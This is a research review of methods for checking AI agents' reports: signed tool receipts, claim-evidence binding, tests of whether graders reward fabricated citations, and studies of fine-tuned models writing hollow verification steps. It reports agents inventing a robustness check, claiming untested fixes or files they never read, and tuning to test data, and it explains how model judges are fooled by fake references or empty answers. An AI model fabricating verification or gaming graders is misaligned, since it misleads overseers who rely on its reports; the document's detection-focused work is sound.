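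The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* says that AI agents must not add Signed-off-by lines, a legal certification reserved for people. The person submitting the code must review everything the AI generated, add their own line and take full responsibility. The ban names only Signed-off-by, but the rules also address unsupported claims of testing. An assistant that fixes a bug must build the fix and verify that it works, or state explicitly that it couldn't, because maintainers "currently waste too much time analyzing unverified reports and untested fixes".

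For part of 2026 the project also required an "Assisted-by" line on changes made with AI. The line named the agent and the model version, according to the format Bart Van Assche (2026) quoted on the kernel's mailing list in March. He noted that the project's checking script flagged the new line.

Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that about 10 percent of 18,533 commits for Linux 7.3 carried the line, although developers are thought to use AI much more widely. Some contributors hadn't heard of the rule, and others left the line out on purpose. In *coding-assistants: simplify attribution*, a mailing-list discussion from July, one developer argued that nobody could enforce the rule, because contributors can deny using AI and "there is no definite proof". Jeff Layton (2026), who argued for removal that month, called the resulting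 data "flawed at best".

According to *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (Posch, 2026), maintainers decided in October to drop the AI tag requirement, and by early November it was gone from the documentation. They still want to know how a contributor made a change. A passage from the news site LWN, quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), suggests putting this information in the cover letter, the message that introduces a set of changes.

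Contributors have little reason to add an Assisted-by line falsely, so the line is fairly believable, but its absence is almost no evidence that a contributor worked without assistance. A Tested-by line makes a change look better, so it needs checking.

### How an execution receipt works

Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, describes NabaOS, a system in which the harness signs an execution receipt for every tool call. Suppose a user asks for emails from Alice:

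1. The model requests an email search, and the harness runs it.
2. The harness writes a receipt with an identifier, the tool's name, hashes of the input and the raw output, the number of results, the time and the duration. It also extracts key facts from the output, such as senders and subjects.
3. The harness computes an HMAC-SHA256 tag with a secret key and stores the receipt.
4. The model receives the search output and the receipt's identifier, but not the key.
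5. The model writes its answer and tags each claim with a receipt identifier and a type, such as direct tool output or inference.
6. A verification program looks up each receipt, verifies its tag and compares the claim with the recorded count and facts.

If the model writes that Alice sent five emails and the receipt records three, the program flags the claim. If the model writes "no emails found", the recorded count must be zero. A claim credited to a website must have a receipt for fetching the page. For an inference, such as "Alice seems stressed", the program checks only that the emails exist. A receipt that no claim cites may mean the model left something out.

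Basu writes that changing the result count would invalidate the signature, but the published formula covers only the identifier, tool name, input hash, output hash and timestamp. It omits the result count and the extracted facts, both of which the program uses to judge claims. The model can't edit stored receipts in this design, but someone with access to the store could change a count from 3 to 5 without invalidating the signature. Adding both fields to the signed text would fix this.

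Basu tested the system on 1,800 artificial scenarios in four languages. Of these, 600 were clean and 1,200 contained a planted error, 200 of each type.

| Planted error | Detected |
|---|---|
| A tool call that never took place | 94.2% |
| "Nothing found" when there were results | 91.3% |
| A wrong fact | 89.1% |
| A wrong count | 87.6% |
| An inference presented as tool output | 82.3% |
| A web source the agent never fetched | 78.4% |

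Basu gives an overall detection rate of 91 percent. The rates by language also average 91 percent, but the six rates by type average 87 percent. Both breakdowns cover the same equally divided scenarios, so one of them must be wrong. The system also missed almost 6 percent of the invented calls, which is odd because a lookup for a receipt that doesn't exist should always fail.

The system flagged 4 percent of the clean scenarios and added about 12 milliseconds per answer, with no extra fee. Asking the model twice and comparing its answers detected 45 percent of the errors, flagged 12 percent of the clean scenarios and took 3 to 5 seconds. Two thirds of the answers in this test had an error. If only 5 percent did, the system would raise about 44 correct alarms and 38 false ones per 1,000 answers.

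Step 5 relies on the model to add the tags. Claude added them about 92 percent of the time, GPT-4 88 percent and open models 85 percent. Without tags, the system treats the whole answer as unsupported, though it can still compare counts. A model could also label its inferences as tool output, which is harder to catch than a missing tag.

Basu contrasts receipts with zero-knowledge proofs, which prove cryptographically that a particular model produced a particular output. These proofs take minutes per query, and they don't show that the output is true, since a model can produce a false statement through a correct computation. They would reveal that a company had secretly switched to a cheaper model, but not that the model had miscounted Alice's emails.

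### Keeping the key away from the agent

A signature is reliable only if its key is protected. A coding agent that can read any file on a computer may be able to read the harness's key. *Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) puts signing in a separate program between the agent and its tools. The program signs with Ed25519 and removes the key from the settings it passes to the tools. If the key is in a file, the program needs its own user account so the agent can't open the file.

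Maxwell's receipts also record whether a call completed, returned an error, crashed partway through, or was rejected by the tool before it ran. A receipt can support a claim like "I deleted the file" only if the call completed and the receipt names the right file.

Separate signatures don't reveal a deleted receipt, so the program also links the receipts. Each log entry contains a hash that depends on the entries before it, so removing or reordering entries breaks the chain. In tests, the program rejected all 200 receipts that Maxwell had altered. It can't record calls that bypass it, so if the agent also has a direct command line, a missing receipt doesn't prove that the agent made no call.

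Matching sentences to receipts was much less reliable than verifying the receipts. In 60 live runs, the system caught 25 of 26 false claims but also flagged 13 of 34 honest answers. Six of these false alarms involved tool names that the system didn't recognise. The other seven involved sentences of the form "attempted X, but failed".

Maxwell argues that a false alarm causes only one retry, while a missed fabrication can corrupt later work. That is reasonable for the unfamiliar tool names. But a user needs honest reports of failure, and sending them back for revision could lead the model to drop them. Maxwell founded the company behind the software, so an independent test would be useful, especially as the live sample is small.

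### What a valid receipt leaves open

A validly signed receipt may record a false result from the tool. As Maxwell notes, a faulty or malicious server can report success for a failed action and still get a valid signature. Someone has to inspect the file, booking or database entry to find out whether the action succeeded.

A tool can also work correctly but describe its result misleadingly. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (Jeffries, 2026) studies a research assistant that the Pilsudski Institute in New York uses for an archive of 17,807 historical documents. The archive has 4,772 documents dated 1920, but the search tool fetched at most 20 and reported "Found 20 document(s)". If an agent then writes "the archive has 20 documents from 1920", the claim is false but matches the tool output, and a receipt with a result count of 20 would support it.

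A formatter is the code that turns a tool's result into text for the model. Jeffries identified four faults in such text and wrote 40 test cases, ten for each fault. Each case described the same tool result twice, once incompletely and once clearly. Three models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) answered each version five times, a total of 1,200 runs. Eight cases were used to adjust the grading, so the main results come from the other 32.

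For each case, Jeffries also gave three model verifiers a false answer and one version of the tool output, and asked whether the output supported the answer.

| What the incomplete text left out | Answers with unsupported claims, incomplete → clear | False answers accepted by verifiers, incomplete → clear |
|---|---|---|
| The search covered only the first million characters | 100% → 8% | 30 of 30 → 0 of 30 |
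| The list of results was cut off | 62% → 0% | 30 of 30 → 0 of 30 |
| The page number was an estimate | 100% → 20% | 30 of 30 → 0 of 30 |
| The number identified a document, not a scanned page | 100% → 94% | 18 of 30 → 14 of 30 |

For the first three faults, clearer text changed 90 acceptances to rejections, although the false answers stayed the same. A second model that reads the same tool output as the first therefore adds little protection against a misleading formatter.

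A further experiment showed that the verifiers needed both the missing facts and the right question to reject every false answer. Jeffries had two models judge 46 false answers written by agents. Given only the tool output, the models accepted 96 percent when asked whether the answer was supported and 98 percent when asked whether it was correct. When also given the missing facts, they still accepted 61 percent as supported but none as correct.

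Clearer text hardly helped with the document numbers. The user had asked for the number of a scanned page, but the output contained only a document number. Even when the output labelled it as a document number, only 7 of 120 answers correctly stated that no scan number was available. All but two of the archive's document numbers are also valid scan numbers, so using one as a scan number opens an unrelated page without an error message. Jeffries concludes that software has to enforce the difference, for instance by refusing a document number where it needs a scan number.

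The clear versions also contained instructions, such as one not to tell the user that a term was absent, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the missing facts. The agents couldn't make further tool calls, and Jeffries chose cases around known faults, so the rates don't measure how common such faults are. When Jeffries asked a coding agent to compare formatters with the underlying code, it found misleading ones outside the archive too, in two open-source agent systems, OpenClaw and Hermes.

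Finally, the sentence may not follow from the output. The fictional coding agent could attach a valid receipt for its run of 41 date tests to the sentence "all 212 tests passed". Anyone who verified only the signature would accept the claim. Basu's comparison of counts would catch this example but, as Basu acknowledges, can miss a subtly misleading paraphrase.

### Binding the claim, the passage and the run

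A genuine citation and execution log can be attached to an answer they weren't produced for. Suppose an agent opens a report on Monday and makes a claim that the report supports. Someone then attaches the citation and log to a different claim made on Tuesday. Each would pass a separate check, because the cited passage exists and the log is intact.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Actions with Receipts*, prevent this by computing one hash over everything that belongs together:

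joint hash = SHA-256(label ‖ run ‖ claim ‖ position ‖ passages ‖ settings)

The sign ‖ means the parts are joined end to end. The label is fixed text that distinguishes these hashes from others. "Run" is a hash of the ordered events up to and including the answer, and "claim" is a hash of the claim's exact words. "Position" is where those words appear in the answer. "Passages" is a hash of the list of source passages, including each one's document, location and quoted text. "Settings" identifies the run's setup, including the collection of sources.

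To verify the receipt, a program extracts the claim from its recorded position, rereads the passages and recomputes every hash. Tuesday's claim has different words, so its hash differs from the one in Monday's receipt. A changed source or a reordered log also causes a mismatch.

Hu and colleagues made 1,280 substitutions of this kind, and the design caught 1,275. When they moved claims between answers, checking the citation and a separate log caught 18 percent of the moves. Adding a shared run number raised this to 23 percent, and the joint hash raised it to 99 percent. Verification took about half a millisecond per run, while repeating the agent's run took almost 17 seconds.

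The joint hash doesn't use a secret key, so anyone who can rewrite the whole record can also compute a new hash to match. The design therefore depends on the software recording the run being trustworthy. A harness could add protection by signing the joint hash with a key the agent can't access.

Even a perfect binding doesn't make a claim true. In a basic test on 128 questions, Hu and colleagues used the title of the top search result as the answer. Every receipt was valid, but only about 8 percent of the titles matched the correct answer.

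Hu and colleagues therefore report separately whether the passage supports the claim. In a set of 384 claim–passage pairs, a simple rule that accepted a claim if the passage contained at least half of its words wrongly accepted 32 percent of the unsupported claims. A stricter rule that also checked for conflicts between claim and passage wrongly accepted 7 percent, and 9 percent on kinds of error that they had kept out of its calibration.

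## Testing whether a grader rewards the look of verification

A receipt or log is useful only if the grader consults it, and many graders read just the answer. If a grader favours answers with invented references, a benchmark that uses it will overrate models that invent them, and a model trained on the grader's scores will learn to invent more.

Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, measured how often a grader's habits change an evaluation's result. Three model judges each compared 20 pairs of older and newer coding agents on 250 software problems. In eight of the 60 comparisons, the judge's scores indicated an upgrade that the test results couldn't establish. In a separate test on customer-service tasks, one judge reversed a nine-point gap between two agents because it penalised a procedural habit that didn't affect the benchmark's own reward. On training, Li cites Gao and colleagues,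 who found that optimising a model against a fixed reward model eventually lowers the true quality while the measured reward keeps rising.

### The paired insertion test

Answers with references are often longer and better in other ways, so a high score doesn't show that the references earned it. To isolate their effect, an evaluator changes only the signal:

1. Collect answers that contain no verification signals.
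2. Copy each answer and insert one unbacked signal, such as a fabricated reference. Leave every other word alone.
3. Ask the grader which version is better. Put the version with the signal first in half of the pairs, because many model judges favour whichever answer comes first.
4. Count how often the version with the signal wins.

Suppose an evaluator does this with 200 answers about cleaning medical records, and the version with the invented reference wins 130 times, or 65 percent. A grader that ignored the reference would pick each version about 100 times. The standard error of that count is √(200 × ½ × ½), or 7.1, so the result is (130 − 100)/7.1 = 4.2 standard errors above chance. Luck would produce a gap this large less than once in 10,000 tests. The true win rate probably lies between 58 and 72 percent.

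This calculation treats the pairs as independent. If the 200 answers came from only 50 questions, the uncertainty would be larger, and the evaluator should calculate it by resampling whole questions.

A forced choice can also make a weak preference look strong. When two answers differ only in their references, even a slight preference for references determines which one the grader picks. One solution is to allow ties. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) found that model judges always called a tie between two identical answers. Another solution is to attach the signal to the worse of two different answers. If the grader picks the better answer in 90 percent of pairs without the signal and in 70 percent with it, the signal has lowered the grader's accuracy by 20 percentage points.

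### Controls

A preference for the longer version could have produced the 65 percent by itself. The evaluator therefore inserts other texts at the same place in the same answers. These results are also invented:

| Inserted text | Wins out of 200 | What it controls for |
|---|---|---|
| One invented reference | 130 (65%) | – |
| A neutral sentence of the same length | 108 (54%) | Length |
| Three invented references | 144 (72%) | Number of signals |
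| A real reference that supports the answer | 134 (67%) | Backing |
| An off-topic sentence with a name, a year and page numbers | 102 (51%) | Any specific-looking detail |

The neutral sentence wins 54 percent of the time, so the reference accounts for about 11 of the 15 points. The standard error of that difference is about 5 points, so it is only 2.3 standard errors from zero. The evidence that a reference raises the win rate is weaker than the first calculation suggested, and a careful evaluator would collect more pairs.

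The real reference scores barely higher than the invented one, so there is no sign that the grader distinguishes them. For a signal like "all 212 tests passed", this control is informative only if the grader also has the execution log. A grader that uses the log properly should reward the sentence when the log supports it and mark it down when the log doesn't.

### Fake authority and model judges

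Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, built an early version of the test with 150 pairs of answers. A language model invented a plausible book, with an author and year, and added it to one answer as a source. In their example, the worse answer received the fake source, so an unbiased judge should have kept its original verdict. Ye and colleagues also cite earlier experiments by Chen and colleagues, in which fabricated citations made model judges less accurate. Some judges give different verdicts when asked the same question twice, so a changed verdict alone does not show this kind of bias. The evaluator also needs to know how often verdicts change without the insertion.

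Some tests change too many things at once. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026), a model adds one or two fake citations and academic jargon to a wrong answer, while the right answer is rewritten in a casual, hedged style without formatting. A judge that then picks the wrong answer may be reacting to the citations, the jargon or the changes to the right answer. This is a reasonable stress test, but it can't isolate the effect of a citation.

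Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, changed only the reference lists of answers to scientific questions. They used 169 pairs of answers and four open models as judges, which had no access to the sources. Changing the publication years to future years or wrong past years, or scrambling the words of the titles, reduced a judge's preference for the answer by 5.9 to 20.1 percentage points.

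The fourth change swapped the web addresses among the references, so that each title led to the wrong page. Every title and address still looked normal, and preference fell by only 2 to 4 points, a drop that was significant for just two of the judges. The judges also penalised wrong past years more than future years, although a future year is obviously wrong. Both results suggest that the judges mostly responded to the look of the references. But the experiment damaged existing references and didn't test whether adding a well-formed fake one helps an answer.

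*Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar, 2026) included the control with a real citation. The study combined true and false claims with real and fabricated citations, added a baseline without citations, and tested seven models on 220,564 prompts. Both kinds of citation increased hallucination rates. The increase was largest, at 3 to 22 percentage points, when a fabricated citation accompanied a true claim. Deference to authority can't be the whole explanation, because a model that simply believed every cited claim should still get the true ones right. The prestige of the cited journal made almost no difference. The benchmark measures how models respond to a claim, which may differ from how they score someone else's answer.

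Some judges have accepted answers with no content. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that GPT-4o wrongly accepted answers consisting only of punctuation up to 35 percent of the time, though GPT-4o is an old model by now, so that figure is weak evidence about current judges. Openings such as "Let's solve this problem step by step" can have the same effect on their own. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a model that discovered such openings without help during training and ended up writing little else. *One Token* also reports training judges that almost never accepted these answers, so developers can train a judge to resist a known trick, but new tricks may still work.

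The best test on recent judges found no detectable effect. Li took the work of 21 coding agents on 100 problems and had GPT-5 mini, GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash each assess it three times, once with the code change alone, once with the agent's final message added, and once with a placebo text added. Li had predicted that the agents' messages would lead judges to accept more failed code, but none of the three showed a detectable increase.

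In all three versions the judges could read the code, so they didn't have to rely on the message. The result doesn't apply to a judge that has only the agent's report. Li also cites a study by Advani in which confident closing messages misled judges on a different benchmark.

Li also found that the more capable an agent was, the more often judges accepted its failed code. Across eight configurations of one coding agent, the rank correlation between capability and false acceptance averaged 0.94. This correlation doesn't explain why the judges erred, but it means that a judge may do worse on answers from newer, more capable models than on the answers it was tested on. Evaluators should therefore repeat the insertion test whenever the graded model changes.

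### Citations and people's trust

People make many of the preference judgments used in training, and they respond to citations too. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, ran a randomised trial with 303 people. Each participant asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The answers came with zero, one or five citations, depending on the participant's group. Some participants got citations from the top results of a web search on the answer, while others got random links from other people's questions.

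| Citations | Average trust |
|---|---|
| None | 7.73 |
| One | 8.10 |
| Five | 8.17 |

One citation raised trust by about 0.4 points, and four more added nothing measurable. Ding and colleagues' figures only weakly support their conclusion that trust rose even when the citations were random. In their regression, citations add 0.394 points, but 0.268 is subtracted if they are random, which leaves a gain of 0.13. A rough calculation from the group sizes gives a standard error of about 0.11, so chance could explain that gain.

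The subtraction is doubtful. The citations appeared as bare numbers, and participants could see the address only by holding the mouse over one. They did so for 193 of 1,976 answers, or 9.8 percent. In the other 90 percent, random and relevant citations looked the same, so the random ones could do little to lower trust. The 87 people with random citations may simply have been less generous raters than the 110 with relevant ones. The trial is therefore good evidence that bracketed numbers increase trust and that few people check where they lead, but poor evidence of how much irrelevant citations reduce trust.

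Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, studied a much larger group in a more natural setting. Visitors to a website asked questions, compared answers from two anonymous models with web search, and voted for the better one. The analysis covers more than 12,000 votes. It uses a Bradley–Terry model, in which a coefficient β for some feature of the answers changes the chance of winning:

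P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(−βd))

Here d is the normalised difference in that feature between answers A and B, with everything else equal. β was 0.209 for the number of citations, so an answer one unit ahead would win about 55 percent of the time.

For some 800 conversations, Miroyan and colleagues also had a model check whether the cited pages supported the claims. The coefficient relating citations to votes was 0.285 for supporting citations and 0.273 for irrelevant ones, so voters seem to have rewarded irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones. These are correlations, and answers with more citations may also have been better in ways the analysis didn't capture.

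Researchers seem harder to impress with citations. On *SciArena* (2025), a similar site where scientists compare answers about the research literature, supporting citations were associated with more votes (0.155) and irrelevant or contradicting ones with fewer. Hou and colleagues reanalysed 12,249 comparisons from that site. After controlling for length, content and variety of sources, they found that an answer with a citation count one standard deviation higher was 3.5 percentage points less likely to win. In their smaller set of 169 pairs, people also penalised answers whose citation numbers didn't match the reference list, but the four model judges did not measurably do so.

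Even in expert settings, graders can reward the look of verification. *OmniScientist* (2025) reports that answers with more citations consistently did better in votes on its research platform. In one comparison of literature reviews, the number of citations almost decided the result, and answers that discussed a few important works in depth often lost to ones that cited many briefly.

*News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) found that users did not clearly prefer reliable news sources to unreliable ones. The effect of citation count was also no longer significant in conversations where both answers cited news. This fits the trial by Ding and colleagues, in which going from no citations to one mattered more than going from one to five, but the smaller sample of such conversations could also have hidden a real effect.

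The studies give little reason to expect that a model trained on ordinary users' votes will learn to cite accurately. Votes from specialists who can open the sources are better, and telling the specialists to open them would probably help.

### Full marks for an invented check

A grader can also miss a false account of how research was done. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran eight combinations of model and harness on 100 research tasks each. In one run, an agent built on DeepSeek V4 Pro compared two historical texts, one stressing environment and the other heredity. Its report described a robustness check in which it supposedly catalogued 30 notes on environment in the first text and 14 assertions about heredity in the second.

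The code contained no such catalogue, only 21 features that the agent had itself scored as 0, 0.5 or 1. The report also stated that the agent had coded both texts in full, although the downloads had stopped partway. A model grader gave the work 1.0, the highest score, on every dimension without ever comparing the report with the executed code.

This one case doesn't show that the invented check raised the score, because the grader might have given 1.0 without it. An evaluator could settle this by running the insertion test in reverse, which means deleting the paragraph about the catalogue and grading the report again, then doing the same with other reports.

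Fei and colleagues also measured how much a run's code, logs and data files help a judge. They compared two judges, both built on Claude Opus 5, against human experts' labels for 50 runs.

| | Judge with the transcript only | Judge with code, logs and data |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the experts' failures it found | 63.5% | 80.7% |
| Share of its reported failures that the experts confirmed | 70.2% | 85.4% |
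| Agreement with the experts (kappa) | 0.53 | 0.75 |

The files probably explain part of the improvement, but the judges differed in other ways. The first made its assessment in a single call, while the second followed a detailed rubric and could run code and take up to 90 steps. Fei and colleagues had also refined their list of failure types on the same 50 runs, so agreement may be lower on new runs.

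Across all 800 runs, the second judge found claims that nobody could trace to the code or logs in 60.5 percent.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Evidence it has | Cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge with search | Catalogues and cited pages | Several searches and page loads per reference | Can't open some pages, misjudges support, and has no record of the agent's actions |
| Judge with logs and files | Commands, outputs, code and data | Up to 90 minutes per run in the AutoResearch study, and longer for some | Overlooks details in long logs and believes misleading tool output |
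| Deterministic check | The particular facts it tests | Programming time, then very little per answer | Misses everything else, and an agent can learn to satisfy it |
| Human spot check | Whatever the person can open | Skilled working time | Covers few answers, and fails if the person reads only the answer |

*RAILS* (2026), a proposed system for settling payments between agents, ranks evidence by how independent it is of the agent. An agent's own report ranks lowest, and a report it has signed ranks next. Statements from outside witnesses and receipts from outside systems rank higher, and neither outranks the other. *RAILS* treats a verdict as only as strong as the weakest evidence it relied on. By this rule, if a judge reads the log but relies on the agent's own report for one step, its verdict is no stronger than that report.

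The simplest way to avoid that is to settle each factual point with a program. *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation* (2026) describes a program that checked whether agents had made the code fixes they declared. Four of the ten claims about code failed, but with so small a sample, the true rate could be very different.

A program can also give a judge evidence that the agent's report doesn't provide. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) uses software to record which files an agent opened, then gives a model judge that record and the agent's report. The judge decides whether the agent claimed to have read files it never opened. The method needs a judge because the program can't interpret a sentence like "I reviewed the whole folder".

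Deterministic checks can reject sound work and reward flawed work. Fei and colleagues describe an otherwise sound chemistry project that scored zero because its result file was missing two pairs of brackets. In another run, an agent called the scoring program 128 times and kept the settings that scored best on the test data. The score was accurate, but it no longer measured what the benchmark's designers intended.

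A judge that can run its own checks is more flexible. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) describes a system that extracts an agent's claims, works out what would have to be true for them to hold, runs the necessary checks and returns the evidence with its verdict. On 445 recorded runs of command-line tasks, it was more accurate than the best judge that only assigned scores. In one case, it produced a counterexample that anyone could run, showing that the benchmark had rewarded a program that violated the task's stated conditions. Unlike a score alone, such a verdict comes with evidence that a person can examine and use to dispute it.

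People still have to check a sample of answers, including some that passed every automatic test. If 5 percent of answers contain an unbacked signal, a random sample of 60 will include at least one about 95 percent of the time. If the share is 1 percent, a sample of that size will include none more than half the time. The checkers also need the logs and sources, because when Gurram's annotators had only the answers, they made the same mistakes as text matching.

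The sample has to come from the current model. When Li corrected judges' scores using error rates measured on an agent's previous version, the average error in comparing the two versions rose from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points.

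## How training on worked transcripts can teach the wording of a check without the check

A model can learn to write the wording of a check without doing the check, even if no grader rewards it. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers often use worked transcripts, which spell out each step of a solution, including checks and their verdicts. In a good transcript, every verdict follows from the text before it. The model may learn to work out the verdict from that text, or it may learn only that lines of a certain kind end in "none matches, drop", and it can reproduce the training transcripts either way.

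### What the training loss measures

During SFT, the model is given a transcript up to some point and predicts the next token. The loss for that token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token in the transcript. Under this method, called teacher forcing, the model then predicts the following token from the correct text, whatever it predicted before. If it predicts a wrong verdict during training, it therefore never has to continue from that verdict.

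Suppose nine in ten checks in the transcripts end in the verdict "drop", and one token in a hundred is a verdict. A model that ignores the evidence and always gives "drop" a probability of 90 percent has an average loss of −(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or 0.33, on the verdicts. This adds only 0.003 to the average loss over all tokens, which a developer would hardly notice.

Measuring the loss on verdicts alone would help, but a model trained on the same transcripts several times may predict their verdicts from memory. Free generation, in which the model solves a new problem and continues from its own text, shows whether it learned to check or learned only the wording.

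### Patel's puzzle experiments

Patel (2026), in *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought*, studied this problem with nine kinds of puzzle from a public competition. Patel wrote programs that solve the puzzles and write out their steps as reasoning, then fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter NVIDIA model on these transcripts. The training changed only an adapter, a set of added weights about 3 percent the size of the model.

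On four kinds of puzzle, including Roman numerals and unit conversion, the model then got at least 99 percent right. It failed on cryptarithms, equations in which symbols stand for digits and the meaning of each operator sign is also hidden. To solve one, a program has to try an assignment of digits, test it against all the equations, and go back and try another if it doesn't fit. Patel's program solved about 71 percent of them. The model solved between 1 and 7 percent, although Patel tried eleven transcript designs.

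The failure didn't show in the training loss, which fell to about 0.001 in one of these runs. That corresponds to a probability of 99.9 percent for a typical token. The length limit doesn't explain the failure either, because accuracy was equally low across designs, while the share of answers that reached the limit ranged from 1 to 87 percent. Three other models trained on the same transcripts solved 1 to 4 percent of the problems.

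Patel found an even wider gap between training and free generation when transcripts opened with words the model doesn't normally use, such as "Bit" instead of "I". Under teacher forcing, the model reproduced these transcripts with 92 to 95 percent fidelity. In free generation, it never started an answer that way, so it never used the procedure it had learned.

### Correct arithmetic, wrong verdict

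To find out what went wrong in the cryptarithms, Patel audited 7,566 lines from 100 of the model's transcripts. Patel checked whether each line copied the puzzle correctly, whether its arithmetic was right, and whether its verdict followed from its own numbers. On elimination lines, which reject a candidate, the arithmetic was correct 97 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the type of line, but the verdicts were correct only 16 to 57 percent of the time. In the most common type, with 390 lines, the arithmetic was correct 100 percent of the time and the verdict 34.9 percent.

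In one such line, the model needed a digit whose product with 4 ends in 4. It tried 3, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, and correctly wrote that the products end in 2, 0, 4, 8, 2 and 6. Although "6*4 ends 4" was the match it needed, the model then wrote "none matches -> drop" and rejected the correct operation, an error that checking only the multiplication would miss.

Patel calls this "verdict-as-token", meaning that the model has learned the verdict as a fixed ending for that kind of line. The audit supports this explanation but doesn't fully establish it. The four types of elimination line total 606 lines, or 8 percent of all lines, and lines from the same transcript may share errors. All four types also end in a rejection, so the percentages show only how often a rejection was justified. To tell whether the model's verdicts depended on the evidence at all, one would also need to know how often it wrote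 "match, keep" when there was a match and when there wasn't.

### Removing the search

Patel then put the key to the symbols in the prompt and trained the model again. With the whole key, the model can work out the answer from left to right without searching. Accuracy on 42 puzzles rose from 0.03 without the key to 0.05 with half of it and 0.57 with all of it. Even with so few puzzles, the whole key's effect is far too large to be chance, so the need to search caused most of the failure. The experiment measured final answers, so it doesn't show whether the verdicts became accurate too.

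In another kind of puzzle, the model must find the rule that turns one string of eight bits into another. Patel's hand-written transcripts had correct calculations but stated the rule without showing a real search. Models trained on them scored about 0.05, slightly below the untrained model's 0.08. Patel then had a partly trained model write its own solutions, kept those with the right final answer and trained on them. Accuracy rose from 0.526 to 0.656 after one round and 0.678 after two, though the second gain was within the margin of error.

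Patel's explanation is that the verdicts in the model's own transcripts came from searches it had actually carried out. This is plausible, but the model already scored 0.526 before this training, so it would explain only a gain of 15 percentage points, not the full rise from 0.05. The filter also checked only final answers, and a model can reach a right answer through invalid steps. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) examined a model trained on valid reasoning for grade-school problems. The share of its correct answers that had invalid reasoning was 0.5 percent on problems with 15 operations, 7.5 percent on those with 20 and 31.6 percent on those with 23. On problems like those in training, nearly every correct answer came with valid reasoning, so models can learn the steps properly.

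Patel worked alone, ran each setting once and used small adapters on artificial puzzles. Two much larger models also solved only 0 and 5 percent of cryptarithms, but Patel tried each on just 20 puzzles and didn't fine-tune them. It's also unclear whether better-written lines would have solved the problem, because one of the eleven designs put the evidence for each elimination on the line itself and failed like the others.

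The failure also concerns search rather than checking in general. The winning team trained its model to memorise a catalogue of 4,205 equation patterns with their possible solutions. In its written reasoning, the model only had to recall a short list of candidates and test them against the other equations. The team scored 0.92 across all puzzles, compared with 0.85 for Patel's main entry. A model can therefore learn to write working checks if it has few candidates to test. None of the puzzles involved sources, so the study provides no evidence on whether SFT makes fabricated references more common.

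### How often "let me double-check" changes an answer

Models that reason at length often write "wait" or "let me double-check" before going over earlier work. In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 classify the steps that four models wrote on mathematics problems. Often about a third of the steps were comments on the model's own reasoning. For one model, Qwen3-8B, 40 to 58 percent of those comments were rechecks of an earlier result, and about 85 to 95 percent of the rechecks only confirmed it. Long and colleagues saved up to 20.3 percent of the tokens, with about the same accuracy, by stopping rechecks early when similar ones had rarely found an error.

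Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) found in *First Try Matters* that models rarely change an answer after first reaching it. They collected 3,427 solutions from each of eight models and compared each candidate answer in a solution with the next. Over 90 percent of the passages between two answers left the answer unchanged, and in most models fewer than 2 percent turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first answer took up 17 to 48 percent of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

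A real check of a correct answer should confirm it, so confirmation alone doesn't show that a check was empty. The better test is what happens after a wrong answer. In two small models that Kang and colleagues fine-tuned, the answer that followed a wrong one was right only 4 to 6 percent of the time. Even this low rate doesn't prove that the checks were empty, since a model may detect an error and be unable to fix it.

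In the same experiment, Kang and colleagues tested whether better examples would help by varying the share of training transcripts in which a recheck corrected an error, from none to all. The models became no better at correcting their own errors. In a related experiment, training on transcripts with more rechecking raised accuracy by about 4 points, but nearly all of the gain came from better first answers rather than from corrections made during rechecking.

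These studies look at whether answers change, not at whether the model uses the check. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, tested this by slightly altering the numbers in a step and asking for the answer at once. They did so with the earlier steps intact and again with the earlier numbers altered, and computed

score = ½ × (|change with earlier steps intact| + |change with earlier steps altered|)

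Each change is how much altering the step shifts the probability of the model's original answer. In one example, the earlier numbers were wrong and the written self-check was right, but the model did not use the check and gave a wrong answer.

About 35 percent of the steps that the model Kimi-K2.6 wrote on a mathematics benchmark scored 0.005 or less, meaning they changed the probability by an average of half a percentage point or less. For Qwen3.6-35B, the share was nearly 60 percent. These figures aren't rates of empty checks, because most of these steps were ordinary calculations and only some were self-checks. A low score can also mean that a step was redundant, for instance because the model had already settled on the answer.

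### Training on corrupted reasoning

If a model learns mainly the form of reasoning, it should still benefit from transcripts with the right form but the wrong content. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on about 4,600 mathematics transcripts, which they damaged in different ways.

| Training transcripts | Average accuracy on four benchmarks |
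|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 56.7% |
| Correct | 66.3% |
| Wrong final answers | 63.1% |
| Half of the digits random | 64.2% |
| All digits random | 2.7% |
| Sentences with words such as "wait" removed | 63.0% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All steps replaced with steps from other problems | 44.5% |

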